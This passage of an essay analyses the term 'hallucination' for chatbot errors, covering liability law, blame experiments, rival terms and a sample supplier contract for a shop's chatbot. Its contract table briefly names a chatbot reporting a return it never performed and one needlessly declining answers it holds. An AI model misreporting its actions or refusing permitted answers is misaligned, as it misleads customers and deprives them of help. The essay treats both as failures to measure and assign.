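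The argument about misleading answers is stronger. Suppose a customer asks a shop's chatbot whether a pair of headphones is reliable, and it replies that 90% of buyers gave them five stars. The figure is correct, but it comes from ten buyers, and the manufacturer has since recalled the headphones. Li, Yi and Chen call such answers "not inaccurate" and argue that the main EU laws on AI, data and online platforms largely miss them.

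NIST's definition of confabulation would probably exclude the headphone answer, but NIST covers related problems under other names. It lists excessive reliance on AI as a risk of how people and systems work together. Under "information integrity" it includes content that fails to separate fact from opinion or to acknowledge uncertainty, and under "homogenization" it includes output that is too uniform. Someone who read only the page on confabulation would miss all three, so that definition alone isn't evidence that NIST considered only accuracy.

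The AI Act also bans some manipulation. Li, Yi and Chen argue that the ban depends on intention and would miss a model that learned to flatter users without anyone planning it. The word "purposefully" in the Act gives them some support. However, the ban applies to certain techniques that have either "the objective, or the effect" of distorting behaviour, so a company could not escape it just by showing that it wanted a different result. The requirement of significant harm is a bigger obstacle to applying the ban, since a misleading answer about headphones would almost never meet it.

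Ordinary consumer law fits that answer much better. The EU's 2005 Unfair Commercial Practices Directive treats a commercial practice as misleading if its overall presentation is likely to deceive the average consumer and affect a purchase, even if the information is factually correct. American law on deceptive practices also covers misleading omissions. The legal part of the *Accuracy paradox* article concentrates on the AI Act, the GDPR and the EU's Digital Services Act, so it makes the gap look wider than it is for businesses that sell to consumers. The gap is more serious for political or historical questions, where nothing is being sold and a chatbot might present one contested view as settled.

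Li, Yi and Chen suggest a three-level assessment that could be part of existing audits. Auditors would examine whether the developer tells its customers about known weaknesses, then whether the model signals uncertainty and abstains when it should, and finally whether users of a particular product can check and challenge its answers. The deployer is responsible for the last level. This assessment would be more informative than a single accuracy score, partly because it would record which company could have prevented a problem.

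*Beyond Accuracy*, a 2025 preprint, has a table of hallucinations that includes invented facts and sources, but also flattery, oversimplification, a false impression of consensus and worse answers to badly spelled questions. These are all real problems, but calling them hallucinations makes the label even less useful to a business that wants to know what to fix, because it would then cover an answer that is true and properly sourced but too polite.

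An incident in the published article shows what the wider use of "hallucination" can hide. A ChatGPT user reported that, during a conversation about sushi, the chatbot recommended a nutrition programme and supplied a working link. An OpenAI engineer apologised publicly, called the recommendation a hallucination and said that the company did not run advertisements. That explanation may well have been right, and an irrelevant recommendation could count as output that diverges from the prompt. But if somebody had paid for the recommendation, the user would have needed to know that it was an advertisement, and a test for false statements would not have revealed it.

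## Whether the word shifts blame, and what could replace it

The OpenAI engineer who called the nutrition recommendation a hallucination also apologised for it, so in that case the word did not stop the company from accepting responsibility. But several critics think the word can lead people to blame a machine for something a company did or failed to do.

### The case against the word

The philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater make the best-known version of this argument in *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes*, published in Scientific American. They argue that Macbeth's normally reliable eyesight failed when he hallucinated a floating dagger, whereas a language model produces true and false sentences by the same process. They therefore prefer "bullshit", in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech by someone who does not care whether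 it is true. They think a misleading term spreads misunderstanding of the technology and encourages people to see chatbots as human. They add that treating programs as agents "may" shift blame away from users and programmers, but offer no evidence that it does.

In United Nations University's *The Concern Around Saying AI ‘Hallucinates’*, rector Tshilidzi Marwala writes that the metaphor "lets developers and companies off the hook" by presenting a predictable failure as a charming quirk. Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* (2026) more broadly criticizes policy language in which an AI system "makes" a decision. Such wording blurs the difference between generating an output and deciding to use it, although people choose the data, the objectives and the setting. Brookings also objects that the label "hallucinations" groups together missing sources, unclear prompts,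 tampered training data and unchecked text.

These critics are making three separate claims, which need different evidence:

- The word implies a mind, because only something that perceives can hallucinate.
- The word makes an error look like an accident that nobody could have prevented.
- The word hides which choice caused the error, and so who made that choice.

Suppose the shop's chatbot has repeated last year's refund limit. All three complaints apply to "The chatbot hallucinated". "The model made an error", the wording Fayyad suggested to Northeastern University, doesn't imply a perceiving mind, but it could still describe an accident and doesn't mention the old page. "The shop left last year's policy online and its chatbot repeated it" avoids all three complaints, but somebody has to investigate before writing it.

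Plain words can also direct blame at software, without a psychiatric metaphor. MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Adding AI to the Org Chart* quotes a manager whose organisation had named its AI agent Kevin. When something went wrong, the staff asked, "Why did Kevin make a mistake?" Keene also reports receiving an apology from Google for an error by its AI.

The word "hallucination" does not always suggest an accident. In *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate*, Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) use it throughout while arguing that false output follows from the design of the models. They blame an architecture that always continues the text, training that rewards plausible wording, and later training that penalises refusals. They go too far when they write that a model has no option to abstain, since some models now abstain on about half the questions in a test. Their conclusion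 could also help a company defend itself, because a developer can argue that it was not careless if no current design can avoid false output. The point about penalising refusals is more useful for assigning responsibility, because developers can change how they train and score a model.

### What experiments on wording have found

The following experiments tested other human-like wording, and none compared "hallucination" with another word for the same false answer. At most, they show whether such language can change whom people blame or how much they trust a system.

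The closest study is by Petersen and Almor (2025), in *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*. They asked 122 students to read about "Dr. A.I.", a chatbot whose dangerous health advice put several people in hospital. In one version, Dr. A.I. "made an error", while in the other, a company had created it and the bad recommendation "was generated by" it. The students then rated how responsible the AI, the company and the patients were, on a scale up to 100.

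Petersen and Almor conclude that describing the AI as an agent made people hold the company less responsible. Their statistical model supports this, but the average ratings do not. The company's average responsibility rating was slightly higher when the AI was described as an agent (72) than when it was described as a tool (69), and the AI's own ratings were 50 and 49. Petersen and Almor argue that averages are a poor guide because the ratings clustered at a few values such as 0, 50 and 100. That is a fair reason to use a different model, but theirs also lets the effect vary with experience of AI, so its overall result may not describe a typical student.

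The experiment was also small, with groups of 57 and 65 students. The ratings varied so widely that groups of this size can reliably detect only differences of about 12 points or more. Detecting a 5-point difference between two wordings would take roughly 330 people per wording.

In *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?*, Epstein, Levine and colleagues (2020) described an AI system to participants either as a tool that an artist used or as an artist in its own right. The resulting picture either sold at a prestigious auction or broke copyright law. When the system was described as an artist, participants gave less responsibility to the human artist and more to both the AI and the technologist who had created the learning algorithm. If people judge chatbots the same way, human-like wording would protect the deployer or the user and expose the developer. However, findings about art may not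 apply to chatbot errors such as wrong refund dates. The two descriptions also differed in what the AI did, so the wording alone may not explain the result.

In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test with 815 people in the United States. Most of them read several pages about language models or recommendation systems, in either human-like or plain wording. For example, the human-like version referred to how models "think and make the decisions they do", while the plain version referred to "the mechanisms behind them". Before and after reading, participants ranked the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI by their responsibility for various harms, such as a customer finding a restaurant closed because its chatbot gave the wrong opening hours.

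The wording made little difference. For the responsibility of the developer or deployer, the results from the language-model texts were about five times as likely if wording had no effect as if it had one. For the AI's own responsibility, the ratio was 2.8, which Hou and colleagues consider inconclusive, but it rose to 7.3 when they combined the results for both technologies.

This is the best evidence against a strong blame effect, but it has three limits. The texts explained how AI works and did not describe its errors as hallucinations. Developer and deployer were a single option, so the survey could not detect blame moving between them. And people's rankings of users and developers may be hard to change in one sitting, since a separate text about the dangers of AI did not noticeably change them, even though it greatly changed people's views of AI's effect on society.

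One experiment did find a shift in blame. In *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (Kropp, Bedard and colleagues, 2026), more than 1,200 managers reviewed documents containing deliberate errors. When the researchers attributed a document to an AI "employee" instead of an AI tool, managers found 18% fewer errors. They also assigned 9 percentage points less of the responsibility to themselves and 8 points more to the AI. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy gives the drop in checking as 16%. The effect appeared among managers whose organisations already listed AI agents on their organisation charts, with little sign of it among the rest.

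The results of experiments on trust are similarly mixed. Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024), in *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, showed 954 people pairs of imaginary products, one with a human-like description and one without, and asked which they would trust. Overall, people did not favour the human-like descriptions. In the first of the two studies, people chose products described with verbs of thinking, such as "know" or "decide", between 54% and 64% of the time, but the effect seemed to depend on the product as well. The University at Buffalo (2025) reports a survey of more than 300 working adults, some of whom read that an AI system was highly competent. After a major error, that description did not restore their trust.

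There is better support for the narrower claim that the way a machine is presented affects whether people believe it has a mind. In one of two experiments for *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025), 470 people watched one of three short videos about language models, or no video. Presenting the models as companions increased belief that they had mental capacities, such as intentions. This result may not apply to "hallucination", because the word describes one kind of failure rather than a social role.

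The clearest effects came from giving the AI a role, such as employee, artist or companion, and the weakest came from changing the verbs in an explanation. "Hallucinate" is a verb, so its effect on blame is probably small, though this is an inference from quite different experiments. Researchers could easily test it directly by describing the same wrong refund date as a hallucination, an error or an outdated page, and asking people to divide responsibility among the developer, the shop, the customer and the software.

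### What the word does well

"Hallucination" is widely known, and it warns people that a fluent answer may be false. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 31% of participants said hallucinations had greatly reduced their trust in language models, 20% said their trust had fallen slightly, and 49% said it had not changed. At least two had not known about hallucinations before the survey showed them an example. That example seems to have warned one of them, who wrote that it had left them unsure about all the answers they had ever received from AI.

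The word is also a better warning about some failures than others. The students in *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026) most often mentioned faulty citations and invented information. They tended to catch obvious errors in subjects they knew and to miss subtle ones in other subjects. A student who associates hallucination with invented references may not think to check the date of a real page.

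A warning that people understand may not change what they do. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review of experiments, treats scepticism, checking and reliance as separate outcomes, since a person can doubt an answer and still act on it. TechRepublic's *AI Chatbot Warnings May Not Stop Hallucinations, Researchers Say* (2026) reports on a research review that found warning labels may be a weak safeguard for AI advisers that organisations provide. This is a reason to doubt notices in general, so one that says "errors" instead of "hallucinations" might do no better.

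The strongest reply to the argument that "hallucination" shifts blame is that the word has not determined who is liable. Courts punish lawyers for false citations whatever the cause, Air Canada lost a case in which nobody used the word, and the Hangzhou court examined the provider's duties. OpenAI benefited in the Walters case from warnings about false output, but a warning about "errors" could have helped it just as much.

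Ordinary people do not seem to blame the AI most either. The students in Petersen and Almor's experiment gave the company an average of 70 points, the AI 49 and the patients 43. Participants in Hou and colleagues' survey ranked the AI, on average, as the least responsible of the three. In *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), a study of chatbot apologies with 162 people, participants distinguished between the code, the programmer and the company. One described the invented output as "a bizarre and difficult mistake to make", so part of the mystery may come from the failure itself rather than from the word "hallucination".

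The word "hallucination" may do more harm inside organisations than in court. A judge hears from opposing sides, but a busy team that records "the model hallucinated" may stop investigating without checking whether an outdated page or a broken search caused the error. The evidence is mostly individual incidents, such as the invented Hugging Face crisis that began with a saved error page.

### New names for the same failures

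The proposals to replace the word address different complaints:

| Proposal | Avoids implying a mind | Avoids suggesting an accident | Identifies the choice behind the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Confabulation" | No | No | No |
| "Fabrication" | Not entirely | Yes | No |
| "Bullshit" | No | Yes | No |
| "Error" | Mostly | No | No |
| "Error" and "irregularity" | Mostly | No | No |
| Typed incident codes | Yes, if plainly worded | Partly | Narrows it down |
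| Rules that name an actor and a duty | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the duty matches the cause |

In *Confabulating instead of hallucinating in ChatGPT and generative AI errors*, Benning (2023) prefers "confabulation" because it refers to ill-grounded memories, whereas "hallucination" refers to false perception. He reasons that a model's false statements come from probable word patterns rather than from misperceiving the user's prompt. This explanation fits a model that guesses someone's birthday, but it fits one that misreads a document poorly, because the correct text was in its input. "Confabulation" also still compares software with a patient, since heavy drinking and neurocognitive disorders can cause it.

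"Confabulation" has become as ambiguous as "hallucination," the word it would replace. NIST defines it much more broadly than Kim and colleagues do, while PYMNTS distinguishes the two terms, giving a made-up citation as an example of hallucination and an invented company policy as an example of confabulation. A buyer who saw a "low confabulation rate" in a contract would have to ask which meaning the seller intended.

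"Fabrication" accurately describes an invented court case, which is why Judge Wheatley preferred it to "hallucination", but it is the wrong word for an old page that the chatbot repeated correctly. "Bullshit" is too broad. Hicks, Humphries and Slater argue that a chatbot is bullshitting even when its answer is true, so the word doesn't distinguish the wrong refund dates from the right ones. It also describes a speaker's indifference to truth, and they concede that treating ChatGPT as a partner in conversation might be "a bit of a pretense".

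Pantsar and Fabry (2024), in *How Not to Talk About Chatbot Mistakes*, ask what people would lose by giving up all mental metaphors for these mistakes. Engineers would probably lose nothing, but the public would lose a memorable word that some philosophers defend. *Hallucinating with AI* (2025) mentions scholars who accept metaphor in principle and consider "hallucinate" and "confabulate" better metaphors than "bullshit".

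News coverage has presented the pair "error" and "irregularity" as a replacement for "hallucination". But *‘AI lost the prompt!’* (Ariso and Bannister, 2025), the paper behind that coverage, sets out criteria for new terms and does not try to settle the debate. It takes the distinction from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein. An error is a mistake that other people can make sense of, whereas an irregularity is incomprehensible because it violates a certainty that meaningful language depends on. A wrong refund date would be an error, while telling the customer to return the headphones before the shop was founded might count as an irregularity.

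This distinction is based on how the output seems to a reader, not on what caused it. All six faults that could produce the date of 31 March would count as errors, so the label would not help the shop work out what to repair. The distinction may still be useful for judging danger, because readers are likely to notice an irregularity that makes no sense to them but can miss an ordinary error.

Good survey evidence on which name researchers prefer is hard to find. Kim and colleagues did not ask in their survey what to call the failures, and Maleki and colleagues collected published definitions, not preferences. Researchers' usage doesn't suggest that they are about to adopt plainer language. According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), Ibrahim and Cheng found that human-like descriptions were becoming more common in the abstracts of computer science papers.

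### Recording the type of each failure

An organisation can use "hallucination" in conversation but record errors by type. *A Practitioner-Accessible Error Taxonomy for the Missing Layer of AI Safety Classification*, a proposal on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives each pattern of error a letter. For example, C stands for uniform confidence regardless of the evidence, G for a partial analysis presented as complete, and I for a gap filled with a plausible invention. According to the proposal, NIST's "confabulation" and Microsoft's "hallucinations" each merge six patterns that should be separate.

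The letters are more precise than a single label, but they overlap. A refund limit that the chatbot invented and stated with its usual confidence would be both C and I. They also leave out who could have prevented the error. A more useful record would separate what anyone can observe from what the organisation has concluded, as in this one for the headphones:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Answer given | Return deadline of 31 March |
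| Correct answer | 17 March |
| Evidence in the log | Last year's policy page, which the answer matches |
| Type | Outdated document |
| Confidence in the type | High |
| Who controlled the cause | The shop's website team |
| Harm | Customer lost the refund |
| Repair | Remove the page and check for other old copies |

The staff member who takes the complaint can complete the first two rows without knowing how the chatbot works. If the log is missing, the type should be "undetermined", because requiring a guess would make the records look more informative than they are.

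### Rules and contracts that name a duty

Brookings recommends that laws reserve "decide" for people and institutions and state which organisation must do what. For instance, a rule should state that a particular contractor uses a face-matching program from a named developer under set thresholds, rather than that "AI verifies identity". Likewise, a policy that "the chatbot must not hallucinate refund terms" could become two duties: the shop must remove old policies within one working day, and the supplier must check every refund deadline against the current policy before showing that deadline to the customer.

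Brookings acknowledges that many state laws already name who must test, disclose and monitor. The main European and Chinese rules on accuracy also place duties on companies. The advice is therefore more urgent for contracts, where a seller may promise a "low hallucination rate" and leave all three words undefined. Suppose a supplier runs the shop's chatbot and its search tool, while the shop provides the policy pages. They could replace that promise with this:

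> Each quarter, an independent reviewer will randomly choose 1,000 of the chatbot's answers to refund questions. The reviewer will compare each answer with the shop's policy on the date of the answer and with the documents in the chatbot's log. The supplier breaches this warranty if any count exceeds the supplier's limit below.

| Type | How the reviewer recognises it | Supplier's limit | Who must repair it |
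|---|---|---|---|
| Misread document | The log contains the current policy, but the answer contradicts it | 9 | Supplier |
| Unsupported term | No document in the log covers the point, but the answer states a term anyway | 9 | Supplier |
| Wrong firm | The answer matches another firm's policy | 9 | Supplier |
| Outdated document | The answer matches a page that the shop should have removed | None | Shop |
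| Undetermined | The answer is wrong and the log is incomplete | 9 | Supplier, which keeps the log |
| Needless abstention | The log contains the answer, but the chatbot declines to give it | 50 | Supplier |
| Unperformed action | The chatbot reports a return that the returns system never received | 0 in all conversations that quarter | Supplier |

The reviewer sorts answers by the evidence in the log, so nobody has to explain what happened inside the model. A miscalculated date and a false premise that the chatbot accepted would both count as misread documents if the correct policy was in the log. The limit on abstention stops the supplier from passing the test with a chatbot that rarely answers. Software can check the last type in every conversation by comparing the chatbot's messages with the returns system's records.

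A limit of nine allows for chance. Suppose both sides consider five misread documents per 1,000 answers acceptable. If the limit were also five, a supplier with exactly that error rate would exceed it by chance in about 38% of quarters. With a limit of nine, that falls to about 3%. A supplier with twice the acceptable rate would exceed nine in about 54% of quarters and would have about a 96% chance of doing so at least once a year. These figures assume that errors occur independently, which would be wrong if the chatbot repeatedly misread one badly worded policy.

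The clause is more expensive to support than a slogan. Each review of 1,000 answers, at three minutes an answer, would take 50 hours, which a small shop could not justify for headphones. The shop could test 200 answers and accept a wider margin of error, or share the cost with other shops that use the same supplier.

### Objections to sorting failures by type

Outsiders often can't tell why an answer was wrong. A customer sees only the date, and the experiments with planted faults showed that even a deployer may have trouble when an agent works in several steps. Classifying errors by type therefore depends on logs, and any contract or rule that uses these types has to require somebody to keep logs. Counting undetermined errors against the supplier gives it a reason to keep them. This is harsh on a supplier whose records fail through no fault of its own, but the shop would be even less able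 to reconstruct them.

Companies could also reclassify errors to look better. If a supplier's chatbot misread 14 documents and the supplier persuaded the reviewer to attribute five of those errors to outdated pages, it would meet the limit of nine without improving the chatbot. An independent reviewer reduces this risk, as does requiring the supplier to produce the old page from the log. Publishing the total number of wrong answers beside the types would also help, because reclassifying an error does not change the total. Pieces' "severe" rate shows that a finer category can make a figure harder to understand if the seller alone defines the category.

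The most serious objection is that a broad word is better than a precise one for people who have lost money or suffered harm. If rights depended on the type of failure, a customer might have to prove that a chatbot had misread a page rather than repeated an old one, using records that only the companies hold. A shop could even write terms that accept liability only for "fabrications". Moffatt recovered his money without showing why the chatbot was wrong, and under the new EU product rules an injured person can claim the full amount from either company.

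The type of error should therefore affect how companies fix the system and divide the costs between them, but not the customer's right to compensation. The customer with the headphones should only have to show that the shop's chatbot gave the wrong date, that they reasonably relied on it, and that they lost the refund as a result. The shop and its supplier can then use the log to decide which of them pays.
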